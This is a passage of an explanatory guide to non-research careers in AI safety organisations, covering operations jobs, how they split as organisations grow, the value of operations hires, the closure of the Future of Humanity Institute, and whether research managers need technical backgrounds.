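# Operations, management and leadership careers in AI safety organisations

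## What jobs other than research do AI safety organisations have?

AI safety organisations try to reduce the risks from advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help people build weapons. Some are research nonprofits, such as METR in Berkeley, California, which tests how far the most capable AI models can carry out complex tasks without human help. GovAI is a policy institute that studies how governments and companies should handle AI. Training programmes prepare newcomers for the field. The best documented is MATS, which pairs trainee researchers, called fellows, with experienced mentors. Other organisations provide offices and services. FAR.AI, itself a research nonprofit, runs FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. It is also a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that lends projects its legal status and handles their money and employment. Its job advertisement *Business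 Operations Manager* (2024) lists a series of international meetings between AI scientists as one project FAR.AI sponsored. There are also safety teams inside companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and inside governments, such as the European Union's AI Office.

AI safety organisations depend on people who do no research. These people run the payroll, negotiate leases, get visas for new staff, prepare for audits and decide what the organisation should do.

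Most of the written evidence about these jobs comes from a small group of connected organisations. Many AI safety organisations grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good. So did the main career guide, *Operations management*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. The guide is based on a 2017 survey of leaders in the movement and input from 12 people who had done the work, and its editors warn that some of it may be out of date. The other main source is MATS, which takes more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each cohort, according to its *Program Talent Manager* (2026), and runs three or more cohorts a year, so it has a practical reason to learn whom employers want. MATS staff have interviewed employers twice, with 31 interviews in the winter and spring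 of 2024 (yams, Jones and colleagues) and another 23 in the last quarter of 2025. Neither set was a random sample, and both leaned towards technical research. Job advertisements are a useful check because they show what an employer was willing to pay for, although the person hired may end up doing something else.

### Operations, management and leadership

Operations staff keep an organisation running. They handle finance, hiring, staff matters, legal compliance, offices, events and internal systems. 80,000 Hours emphasises the internal systems most. If a colleague asks for access to a document, a competent operations person shares it, and an excellent one also asks why the colleague lacked access and changes how the organisation shares its files.

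Managers are responsible for other people's work. A people manager directs, develops and assesses staff. A research manager keeps researchers' projects on course, but may have no authority over anyone. For example, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, another training organisation, warned applicants in *Research Manager, AI Safety* that fellows and their mentors would set the research directions. Someone can also have a central role in an organisation without being a manager. The person hired for MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* is supposed to know everything that is going on in a cohort, but has no direct reports.

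Leaders decide what the organisation is for and are accountable for the result. In a nonprofit, this is the job of the executive director, or chief executive, who reports to a board that is legally responsible for the organisation. The chief operating officer (COO) is usually second in command and manages internal operations.

One person often does two or all three of these. 80,000 Hours counts management among the functions that operations staff oversee. When METR advertised for a *Director of Operations* to head its operations team, it most wanted experience of managing people, because it had "a significant gap in this area".

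People who come from industry sometimes object to the field's use of the word "operations" altogether. In a factory, operations are the core work, the turning of inputs into outputs, and an operations manager looks for the step that holds up the rest. By that standard the operations of a research nonprofit would be its research, and payroll and office leases would be administration. The critics have a practical complaint too: some advertisements for an "operations manager" turn out to describe keeping the boss's calendar. I

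n an organisation of two to six people, though, the same person will inevitably design the expense system and book the flights, and the field's usage has stuck.

### The jobs one by one

FAR.AI has advertised most of the operations jobs separately, in *Finance Analyst*, *Head of People*, *Recruiter* and *Executive Operations Assistant*. The table's examples of work with fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Community Manager (London)*, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), *Research Manager* and *Senior Research Manager*. The most senior posts come from Center for AI Safety's *Chief of Staff* and SaferAI's *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*. The programme manager's reporting line is inferred from FAR.AI's staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, where a Head of Programs is on the same team as the programme managers.

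| Job | Typical task | Reports to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Prepare the financial reports that each donor's grant requires | Head of Finance | *Finance Analyst* |
| Staff matters | Run payroll, pay levels and performance reviews | COO | *Head of People* |
| Recruiting | Handle five to eight searches at once, from first contact to offer | Head of People | *Recruiter* |
| Legal compliance | Work with outside lawyers to meet local, state and federal rules | COO | *Business Operations Manager* |
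| Office and events | Organise events for fellows and look after their wellbeing | London Director and Community Lead | MATS |
| Executive assistant | Manage leaders' schedules, travel and messages | Chief executive and president | *Executive Operations Assistant* |
| Chief of staff | Keep the leadership team's plans moving and protect the president's time | President | Center for AI Safety |
| Programme manager | Find mentors and propose how to share out fellows among them | Head of programmes (inferred) | MATS |
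| Research manager | Talk to fellows and mentors about what a project needs; comment on papers | Senior research manager | MATS |
| COO | Take on hiring, fundraising and organisation-wide processes | Executive director | SaferAI |
| Executive director | Set the organisation's direction | Board | *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* |

Job titles are a poor guide to the work involved. The Center for AI Safety wants a chief of staff who is a senior operator and can represent its president to outsiders. The AI Alignment Foundation, which raises money for research, used the same title in *Chief of Staff* for someone to keep the contacts database, grant pipeline and event calendar in order. At Coefficient Giving, a large funder, one chief of staff joins the executive team of a division. The work of a "research manager" also varies. The core duty in GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*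 is to run the institute's London fellowships, which MATS would probably treat as a programme job.

### Hard and soft operations

People who run AI safety talent programmes have proposed dividing operations jobs into hard and soft, which is more useful than dividing them by title. Hard operations jobs require training in a profession, such as accounting, law or human resources. Soft operations jobs, such as running programmes or finding talent, depend on judgement about the field. These programme leaders say an organisation can usually fill a hard job with an experienced professional who knows little about AI safety, while a soft job needs someone who cares about the mission and knows the field well enough to notice opportunities an outsider would miss.

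Job advertisements differ in how much knowledge of AI safety they ask for. FAR.AI wanted its *Finance Analyst* to have three to five years' experience in accounting or finance, and did not ask for any knowledge of AI. MATS compares the job of choosing mentors to grantmaking, and wants "real taste about AI safety research" from whoever does it. Requirements for recruiters vary. FAR.AI treated experience of hiring AI researchers as a bonus, but METR required its *Technical Recruiter* to understand its research well enough to interest researchers in it. Jobs that need little knowledge of AI can also be hard to fill, and 80,000 Hours had seen several organisations struggle to find a good bookkeeper.

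People in the field usually use "generalist" for someone in a non-research job that spans operations, programmes and management, but some dislike the term. In 2026, a critic responding to a set of interviews with employers argued that each of these roles is its own specialisation. The critic argued that employers who group all non-technical roles together have not worked out what they need, and will write the wrong job requirements and screen candidates badly. The interviewers conceded that the word was shorthand and could play down specialised skills.

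I think the critic is mostly right about larger organisations.

According to 80,000 Hours, finance demands conscientiousness, a COO needs social and system-building skill, and an executive assistant needs a close personal fit. FAR.AI wanted its *Head of People* to have at least seven years of experience in human resources. But "generalist" is accurate in an organisation's early years, when there is too little of any one kind of work to fill a job.

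### How the jobs split as an organisation grows

In organisations with fewer than about ten staff, the founders do most of the non-research work. yams and colleagues found that organisations of this size seldom looked for dedicated managers, because money was short and the founders generally had the necessary skills. The first operations hire then takes on all the operations work at once. When a recruiter advertised for a *Head of Operations* at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with seven staff and plans for 25, the job included setting up a headquarters, expanding the team and handing out millions of dollars in grants. When METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, the center advertised for an *Operations Manager* to handle tasks that included insurance and desk allocation. The ideal candidate had already been the person who "wore many hats" somewhere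 else.

Organisations with between ten and 30 staff start to have a small operations team, whose members each still cover several fields. FAR.AI had 14 staff in May 2024 when it sought its first business operations manager, who would run the budgets, deal with the accountant and the lawyers, write internal policies and look after the donor database for $80,000 to $140,000 a year. By October it was advertising for an *Operations Generalist* (2024) to take on contracts, compliance, staff policies and recruitment from start to finish. METR, with about 20 people in 2024, was looking for its first dedicated recruiter, to handle all its hiring, and for a head of operations who would report to the COO and manage one or two people. According to METR's *Head of Operations*, contractors handle cybersecurity, legal compliance and financial audits. yams and colleagues reported that organisations of around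 this size begin to feel a strong need for people to manage staff and projects, whom MATS calls "amplifiers".

When an organisation grows past 30 staff, its operations work divides into departments. In August 2025 FAR.AI had around 30 staff and expected to pass 75. Its advertisement for a *Chief Operating Officer (COO)* put departments for finance, people and business operations under the post, each with its own lead. The recruiter reports to the Head of People. A later advertisement for a *Business Operations Manager* has the post reporting to a Head of Business Operations, whereas the 2024 manager reported directly to the COO. People who join at this stage have narrower jobs and more layers of management above them.

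These thresholds are rough, since they come largely from two nonprofits in Berkeley and one round of interviews, and even a well-funded organisation may specialise slowly. METR's *Director of Operations* notice, for example, mentions about five operations staff for six fields: legal, finance, IT, people operations, business operations and recruiting.

### How many people do this work

The only field-wide estimate comes from the talent-programme staff who distinguished hard from soft operations. In spring 2026 they estimated that a few hundred people did non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. They gave no method, and they were launching a training residency for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to see such people as scarce. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, roughly one non-research worker for every ten researchers.

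Individual organisations can differ widely from the one-to-ten ratio. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, in a copy from July 2026, lists 43 staff, of whom only 20 are technical, including a project manager. Seven work in operations, eight in events and programmes, four in communications and four in leadership. Running conferences and a shared office raises FAR.AI's share of non-technical staff, and yams and colleagues noted that most organisations devoted to building the field consist mainly of non-researchers. The ratio could still hold across the field if most researchers work in companies and universities, or alone on grants, where the people who handle their payroll and contracts do not count as AI safety staff. This is a guess, since nobody has published a count by employer, but if it is right, the ratio is no guide to how many operations staff a nonprofit needs.

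## What does operations work do for an organisation's research?

Operations staff save researchers time, but they also make research possible, because an organisation that cannot legally employ or pay anyone will not produce any. This is easiest to see in a new organisation. Suppose five researchers in the United States win a first grant of $1 million and want to leave their university jobs to work on AI safety together. This hypothetical example uses simplified American rules, but founders in other countries go through similar steps.

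### From a first grant to a first payday

The five researchers need an employer before they can spend anything. They can create one by founding a nonprofit, which means registering a corporation with a state, writing bylaws, appointing a board, getting a tax number and applying to the Internal Revenue Service for charitable status. The application can take months, and the paperwork continues afterwards. For example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small charity that supplies operations to university research groups, publishes its application, bylaws, code of conduct, yearly tax filings, annual reports and audited accounts in *Transparency*. A US charity that fails to file its yearly return for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

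The alternative is a fiscal sponsor such as FAR.AI. The funder pays the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project, employs the five researchers, signs their contracts and files the tax returns. In a lighter version, the group has its own legal entity and runs its own payroll, and the sponsor only receives the grant and passes it on. Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle, so at 8% the group would pay $80,000 of its $1 million. The sponsor's board is legally responsible for the money, so it can refuse a purchase or a hire, and its staff may be slow. Five people with one grant should probably accept these drawbacks, because they can start work while a new charity would still be waiting for the tax authority, and they can found their own organisation later.

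A group that founds its own legal entity next needs a bank account. Banks ask for the founding documents, so the group can't open one until the entity exists. A founder who puts the grant into a personal account in the meantime mixes it with private money and may later be unable to show how the group spent it. Once the account is open, one person should request payments and another should approve them, since a small nonprofit where one person does both can lose money to fraud or error without anyone noticing.

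The budget comes next, and new groups often get it wrong by counting only salaries. Five salaries of $120,000 come to $600,000 a year, so $1 million would last 20 months. If employer taxes and benefits add 20%, the cost rises to $720,000 and the money runs out in under 17 months, even without office rent. A group that discovers this in month 14 has to raise money in a hurry or lay people off.

Payroll mistakes hurt people quickly. 80,000 Hours says an organisation's financial system should be close to 100% reliable, because everyone has to be paid on time. The employer also withholds taxes from each salary and sends them to the government. If it spends that money on something else, the tax authority can pursue the people in charge personally. If a researcher works remotely from another state, the employer may need a second set of registrations.

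Each researcher also needs a contract that states whether they are an employee or a contractor, and who owns the code and papers. If the organisation calls someone a contractor who in practice works as an employee, it may owe back taxes and penalties. A departing researcher can dispute the organisation's right to keep using the code if nobody has settled who owns it.

An employer has to apply for most work visas, so if one of the five is not an American, that researcher usually cannot start until the legal entity exists, has money and can produce the right evidence. If the application is late or careless, the group can lose months of work from the person it most wanted, and a researcher who is already in the country may have to leave. 80,000 Hours lists how much legal risk to take among the questions that operations staff face, along with whether to pay for a professional accountant.

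Insurance is easy to forget until something goes wrong. Nearly all US states require employers to insure staff against injury at work. Landlords often want proof of liability cover before a tenant moves in, and board members may refuse to serve without a policy that protects them from lawsuits over their decisions.

Finally, the funder wants to know how the group spent the grant. If the grant is for a particular project, the group has to record that project's spending separately from the first day. A group that tries to reconstruct its records a year later will have to interrupt researchers to ask what each purchase was for, and it may miss the renewal deadline.

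Several of these steps depend on others. Payroll needs a bank account, the account needs a legal entity, and the visa needs an employer that can pay. Researchers could learn to do each step themselves, and founders often do. But one early delay can hold up every step that depends on it, so an experienced person who starts the slow steps early can save more time than the work itself takes.

### More than saving time

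On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tanya Singh discussed four ways that operations adds value. At the time, she helped run the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and was executive assistant to its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Singh found saving other people's time highly motivating. Bostrom's salary was already secure, so a donor could not increase his output by giving more money, but Singh could by taking tasks off him. She also estimated that each hour she spent managing the institute freed more than an hour of other people's time, which is plausible for someone who removes a recurring chore instead of doing it faster.

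Operations staff can also make complex projects possible. Large conferences are the standard example, because they need speakers, a venue and a guest list, and have to run without serious mistakes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who hired and managed operations staff at FHI, told 80,000 Hours that the Future of Life Institute's 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI was "probably more important than any single piece of research" of the time. That is a personal judgement that can't be tested, but it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that five researchers with no organiser could not have held the conference.

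Operations work also helps organisations hire and grow faster. At a start-up, someone who knows how visas work can bring in a foreign researcher months earlier. At a larger organisation, the same skill can determine whether a new grant leads to new staff this year or next.

The last of the four is preventing disasters that could bring down an organisation, such as unpaid payroll taxes. It may be the most valuable, and it is the hardest to measure because nobody learns how bad a prevented disaster would have been.

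Tara Mac Aulay, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected on an earlier episode to treating operations mainly as a way to free up other people's time. In her view, a good operations person also finds out what is holding the organisation back, so that it can do different kinds of work as well as more of the same. Singh partly accepts this point in the other three mechanisms. The disagreement still matters for hiring, because a leader who wants time back can hire an assistant and hand over a list of tasks, while finding the bottleneck takes someone with the experience to see it and enough authority to change things.

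### What one hire is worth in researchers' time

Saved time is the easiest benefit to quantify. Suppose an organisation has 12 researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and one operations hire saves each of them four hours a week. The organisation gains 48 hours a week, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time researchers. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that gain is worth $240,000 a year, well above the $80,000 to $140,000 that FAR.AI offered its business operations manager.

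The result depends heavily on what researchers do with the hours saved. They may spend some of that time on email or go home earlier, which is good for them but adds no research. A second hire also saves less time than the first, who has already dealt with the worst chores. The table is based on the assumption that the second hire saves each researcher another hour and a half.

| Case | Researchers gained | Value a year |
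|---|---|---|
| First hire, all freed time becomes research | 1.2 | $240,000 |
| First hire, half does | 0.6 | $120,000 |
| Second hire, all freed time becomes research | 0.45 | $90,000 |
| Second hire, half does | 0.225 | $45,000 |

If researchers lose half as much time, the first hire roughly breaks even and the second costs more than it returns. An organisation of 12 researchers therefore needs another reason to make a second operations hire, such as a conference or a plan to double in size. With 30 researchers, the same hour and a half per researcher comes to 45 hours a week, and the second hire is worth almost as much as the first was.

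The 12 researchers in the original calculation were together spending 48 hours a week on these tasks, but the new hire has only 40. The hire therefore has to work faster than the researchers did or eliminate some tasks, for example by replacing individual expense claims with company cards. The calculation works only if the hire frees more than an hour for each hour worked, as Singh claims to do. Researchers will also spend some time interviewing, training and managing the new person.

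Other omissions make the sum too low. Losing four hours to scattered ten-minute interruptions probably disrupts a researcher's work more than losing a single afternoon. In small organisations the founders do most of the operations work, and their time is harder to replace. Some operations staff also raise money. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a typical project manager at FHI raised about $1 million a year in grants. Leaders have put much higher dollar values on a good operations hire, but those are guesses about the hire's whole contribution, with no calculations that anyone can check.

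### How much time do researchers actually lose?

There seems to be no published survey of how much time AI safety researchers lose to administration. The best measurements come from American universities. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and government agencies that tries to reduce the paperwork of federal research grants, has surveyed academics three times. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) describes the first, which went to 23,325 academics who led or co-led projects with federal grants.

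*Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that academics spent 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements in the first two surveys and 44.3% in 2018, or about 12 hours a week. These percentages cover only research time, which was about 27 hours a week in 2018, and exclude the hours academics spend on teaching and committees.

If the 12 researchers in the example each lost 12 hours a week, the organisation would lose the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. This is almost certainly too high for an AI safety nonprofit. Masucci found heavier loads on projects with animal or human subjects, on projects with several funding agencies, and outside physics and mathematics. A nonprofit with two or three private donors avoids most of that. The surveys also rely on academics' own estimates, and in 2012 only 26% of those invited replied, according to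 the Federal Demonstration Partnership. Academics who were angry about paperwork may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the estimates.

At the other extreme is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI. An 80,000 Hours guide states that MIRI's researchers spend more than 95% of their work time on research, and credits the operations team for this. This is best treated as MIRI's own claim, since two of its staff contributed to the guide. The guide doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or give a comparable figure from before MIRI had an operations team.

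Even if the claim is accurate, it makes the four-hour saving look optimistic. Five per cent of a 40-hour week is two hours. If administration can't go much lower than that, researchers would need to be spending about six hours a week on it before an operations hire could save them four. Six hours is half the university figure, which is believable for a disorganised nonprofit but less so for one that already runs well. An organisation that wants to use the calculation could ask its researchers to log their administrative hours for two weeks before it advertises the job.

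### A grant that could not become staff

FHI closed despite having money, well-known researchers and, by its members' accounts, exceptional operations staff. Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of AI, and it grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and the accounts that held its grants.

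*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the main account of what went wrong at the institute, written by a researcher who spent many years there. It describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into the institute's account within the faculty, even though the funder and the university had both already approved it. One of the administrators jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford". At five minutes an email, one Oxford is nearly 26 hours.

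The larger loss was in hiring. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant of £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and to the hiring freezes that followed. The institute could rarely appoint senior researchers from other faculties' disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic background. Under those conditions, another £10 million would have made very little difference.

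The faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring in 2020. Lead researchers and many junior ones left. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, moved out of the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and became GovAI. From 2022 the institute could no longer update its website. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The institute's closing statement gives the same sequence of events.

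This account gives only the institute's side. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The philosophy news site Daily Nous also concluded, in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, that the closure seemed to follow from the faculty's decisions, but it took its details from the institute's statement and from Sandberg. The faculty may have had reasons that neither source mentions.

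Sandberg does blame the institute for part of it, saying that it put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty, several times misjudged how a message to other parts of the university would come across, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Better operations might have helped with all of these, since managing relations with a host is operations work too, but probably would not have been enough. Bostrom recalls, as praise, that Singh worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, but an institute that needs such days to keep functioning has a problem that more effort from its staff will not fix. GovAI's departure suggests that the useful operations decision was to change hosts while the team was still intact.

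The same risk applies to the five researchers who choose a fiscal sponsor. They should find out beforehand how long the sponsor takes to hire someone, who can freeze their spending, and whether they can take their money and staff with them if they leave.

### Operations from outside the university

Most university groups cannot leave as GovAI did. BERI helps researchers who keep their university jobs by handling tasks that the university makes slow or impossible. In a call for applicants, it gave examples such as buying equipment, software and food, paying for travel through an Uber account, and hiring experts to support research. The service is free to the groups because donors pay for it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given more than $7 million by July 2022, according to the entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

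BERI does this with very few people. At the start of 2024, it was working with 37 university groups, and its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two (BERI, 2024). This is possible because the universities still handle ordinary payroll, offices and insurance, and BERI deals only with the exceptions. BERI sometimes acts more like a fiscal sponsor, receiving money for another group's programme. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) records a $400,000 grant to BERI for the summer fellowships of SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

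In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people it had helped what would have happened to their projects without it. On average, the 28 who replied said that 35% of the projects would not have happened and 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only one thought that BERI had slowed any project down. These are among the few figures on what operations support does for research, but they probably overstate BERI's effect, because it mostly asked people it had helped recently and about half of them did not reply. The averages also count every respondent equally, however many projects they had. Still, the survey was anonymous, and even half that effect would be impressive for such a small staff.

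The arrangement has limits. One respondent stopped qualifying for support after leaving the organisation that BERI was helping, and had to move the project's operations elsewhere. BERI can hire an expert to help a lab, but it can do little about the university's own decisions, such as whether to renew a researcher's contract.

### When nobody writes things down

Operations staff can also lose the value of their own work when decisions go unrecorded. In 2026 interviews with senior staff who ran AI safety organisations, mostly in governance and in training and support for the field, one person described working at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions. To find out why something was the way it was, this person had to track down former staff, who sent them on to other former staff.

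This is one person's account of one organisation, and the interviewers had only seven conversations and one written reply. But several other respondents described similar consequences, and the interviewers suggested that some organisations may lack systems as much as people. If so, hiring more operations staff will help less than leaders expect, because each new person will work out how the organisation functions without writing it down, and that knowledge will be lost when they leave.

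Six years later, the five researchers have 25 colleagues, and the person who set up the payroll has left. Someone has promised a donor not to spend the donor's money on travel, and someone else has agreed to an unusual salary for a researcher whose visa depended on it. If neither decision was written down, a new finance manager may break the promise or cut the salary for sensible reasons, and only learn about the earlier decision from the donor or a lawyer.

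Writing everything down also takes time. Five people in one room can order laptops without a manual, but they need a short note of each decision that an outsider could later hold them to, such as accepting a grant condition, filing for a visa or signing an unusual contract. Each note takes a few minutes to write while the decision is fresh.

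## What do people managers and research managers do, and must they be researchers?

A manager's job includes noticing when a researcher has spent a month on an experiment that cannot answer the question. In most workplaces the same person also assesses staff and settles conflicts, but AI safety organisations often split the job between a senior researcher, who directs the research, and a research manager, who supports the person doing it. People in the field disagree about whether the research manager needs research experience.

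### A research manager's week

Cameron Holmes gives the most detailed account of the job in *About my Job* (2025). Holmes studied aerospace engineering, spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance, and became a research manager at MATS in London at the start of 2025.

Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They went over the fellow's progress and wellbeing, discussed results, planned experiments and looked for weak points in the plans. Then they set goals for the next week and worked out what to ask the fellow's mentor. Holmes spent roughly another hour a week per fellow on follow-up, though the amount varied a lot. Follow-up included commenting on drafts, tidying meeting notes for the mentor, helping with job and grant applications, and sorting out expenses or access to computing power.

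Fellows need to prepare because they see so little of their mentors. Another MATS research manager, who prefers the title "research coach", writes in *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS* that a fellow and mentor meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research. Fellows take everything else to the research manager, including career plans, quarrels with colleagues and poor sleep.

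Six fellows at 90 minutes each take up nine hours a week. Much of the remaining time goes on the organisation's own projects. Holmes ran events, set up a catering system, looked for new office space and contributed to grant applications. After becoming a senior research manager, Holmes spent less than half the week on fellows and also managed other research managers, who met weekly to discuss anonymised examples of difficult situations.

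Fellows can need much more time than this. Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman recorded the hours in their part of *Insights of an ERA* (2023), a series about a summer fellowship in Cambridge, England, on risks that could end or cripple civilisation. Each fellow took an hour of meetings and half an hour of preparation a week, plus up to three more hours of feedback, informal conversation and messages. The meetings served partly to catch bad plans early. For example, a fellow might plan to use an existing implementation in a software library when there was none.

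Three MATS research managers reported in a recruiting post that fellows, on average, thought research management helped them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, one of the three, noted that with about six fellows per manager, this adds up to the output of one extra fellow. He called the figures plausible but not obviously right. They are the fellows' own guesses, with no comparison group, and people tend to be generous about someone who has been kind to them. Taken literally, 90 minutes of a manager's time would produce about seven hours of extra research in a 40-hour week. That is possible if the manager stops a fellow from running a useless experiment, but less likely in a week when the manager only checks progress.

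Holmes has since become a research manager at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the work is significantly different, according to the MATS coach.

### Which tasks need technical knowledge?

Suppose a researcher has built a detector for lies told by an AI model, and reports that it is right 95% of the time. A manager who has done this kind of research will ask how many of the test statements were lies. If only 5% were, a detector that labels every statement as honest would also score 95%. The manager may then suggest a test with equal numbers of lies and honest statements. A manager without this background can still usefully ask who has checked the result, what would change the researcher's mind and whether the paper will be ready by the deadline. But the researcher could answer all of these questions without discovering that the detector doesn't work.

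The table sorts a manager's main tasks by what they seem to require.

| Task | What the manager has to know |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a result is real | The methods, and the usual ways they mislead |
| Choose the next experiment | The methods, and what others have already tried |
| Decide whether a project is worth doing | The field as a whole, in less depth |
| Comment on a draft | The methods for its claims; only good writing for its clarity |
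| Plan the work and set deadlines | How long such work usually takes |
| Give feedback on working habits | The person |
| Settle a conflict | The people involved |
| Advise on careers | Which employers are hiring, and what they want |

Holmes thinks a deep technical understanding isn't always necessary, since a manager can help a fellow set priorities or work with a colleague while discussing the project only in the abstract. But Holmes warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into uninformative experiments, which are hard to recognise without technical knowledge. MATS staff sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching.

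Filan and his colleagues at MATS expect more technical knowledge than Holmes does. They wrote that a research manager cannot be merely friendly and supportive "without any technical background", and that people in the job often have advanced degrees in subjects such as computer science or physics. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Holmes also thinks a research manager should understand the research landscape broadly and want to keep up with it.

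How much a manager needs to know about the research depends on who else is judging it. At MATS, the mentor does this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with futures that contain vast suffering, advertised for someone to support affiliated researchers who have no line manager. Its *Open Position* notice requires enough previous exposure to the subject to engage usefully with their work, but not deep engagement. That may suit independent researchers who can judge their own work, but it would be risky with beginners.

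### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS sort the people AI safety employers want into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and propose new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research, but their main strength is managing and communicating. Experienced researchers, they warn, often don't fit neatly into one type.

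The definition of an amplifier has since loosened. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS and a co-author of the 2024 study, told Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that amplifiers can read research papers, and compared them to technical programme managers at software companies. He said many great amplifiers never did a master's or PhD in a technical subject, and that some may rely on a technical co-founder. Amplifiers under the 2024 definition could have worked as researchers, but some of the people Kidd described probably could not. An employer that says it needs amplifiers could therefore mean either kind of person.

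The 2024 study is dated, but it is still the main source on how needs change with an organisation's size. Organisations with ten to 30 staff needed managers so much that they preferred amplifiers to iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies preferred iterators, because they had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Some growing organisations had looked for an amplifier with strong research vision, but found that people with vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to look instead for strong social skills and some familiarity with AI safety, since their existing leaders could supply the vision.

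An organisation can want managers most and still need more of other staff. In a discussion of the study, a member of the yams and colleagues team recalled that many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. The same person reckoned that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of their output, which makes the manager "worth" 2.5 to five employees. The one-half share is a guess, and the estimate holds only if the organisation has money for the extra iterators and can find them.

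The 31 interviews show what a well-connected group of employers, researchers and funders wanted in early 2024, but they can't show which hires would produce the most good research. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The study gives no count of interviews for each size of organisation, so the result for organisations with ten to 30 staff may rest on a few interviews. The comparison also leaves out governance organisations for lack of data.

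John Teichman carried out the second study for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. He found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even organisations with money to spare turned away promising beginners and hired people who could work alone. Demand for amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

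Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and he spoke to fewer people in governance. The report is good evidence that supervision was a common complaint, but it doesn't measure how common. Comparing it with the 2024 findings can't establish a trend either, because the two studies drew on different mixes of organisations and Teichman did not formally check how well the earlier findings had held up.

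He describes a shortage of people who can supervise research, and a research manager relieves it only by taking over part of a supervisor's work. Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs three, so the senior researcher can supervise four juniors. If a research manager takes over half of the work with each junior, the senior researcher can supervise eight. If the manager can take over only half an hour of the three, because the rest is judging experiments, the number rises only to just under five. AI safety organisations do not seem to have published figures for the share of supervision that research managers can take over, although they could find it out by asking their senior researchers to keep a log for a month.

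### The disagreement over outsiders

*AI safety is maturing* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026), a small interview study, gives the clearest account of both positions. One participant thought that a research manager needs some background in research, and that a strong project manager without it would struggle. Another thought a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks, so seniority mattered more. The study has too few interviews to show which view is more common. A reader doubted that newcomers could learn the context in weeks, arguing that this would take a great deal of individual mentoring that probably nobody provides.

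In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), 80,000 Hours says that people often don't need to be great researchers to be great research managers, though they do need some familiarity with AI safety research. It says that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. Much of this came from a conversation with Kidd. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, repeats the point about great researchers almost word for word and offers no new evidence for it, so the two sources count as roughly one opinion. That opinion is informed, since Kidd's organisation employs many research managers, but this also gives him a reason to encourage applicants.

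After the Cambridge fellowship, Räuker and Futerman surveyed the fellows anonymously, and a majority replied. Most thought discussing the substance of their projects was considerably more useful with their mentor than with their research manager, though somewhat useful with both. For some fellows, a manager who knew the subject had profoundly shaped the project. Others had less need of such a manager, depending partly on how available and involved their mentor was. Some fellows complained that their managers were too junior. These responses fit the idea that a research manager's technical knowledge matters most when the mentor is absent.

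Large AI companies have faced the same choice. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, called managers its most important hire. It had struggled to fill the post because it wanted candidates with experience in a research or engineering setting, skill in managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for the team's research. In the discussion of the 2024 study, a member of the yams and colleagues team predicted that Anthropic would relax these requirements if a lack of managers held back its growth. Google DeepMind had already done something similar by separating people managers from research leads.

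### Researchers who become managers

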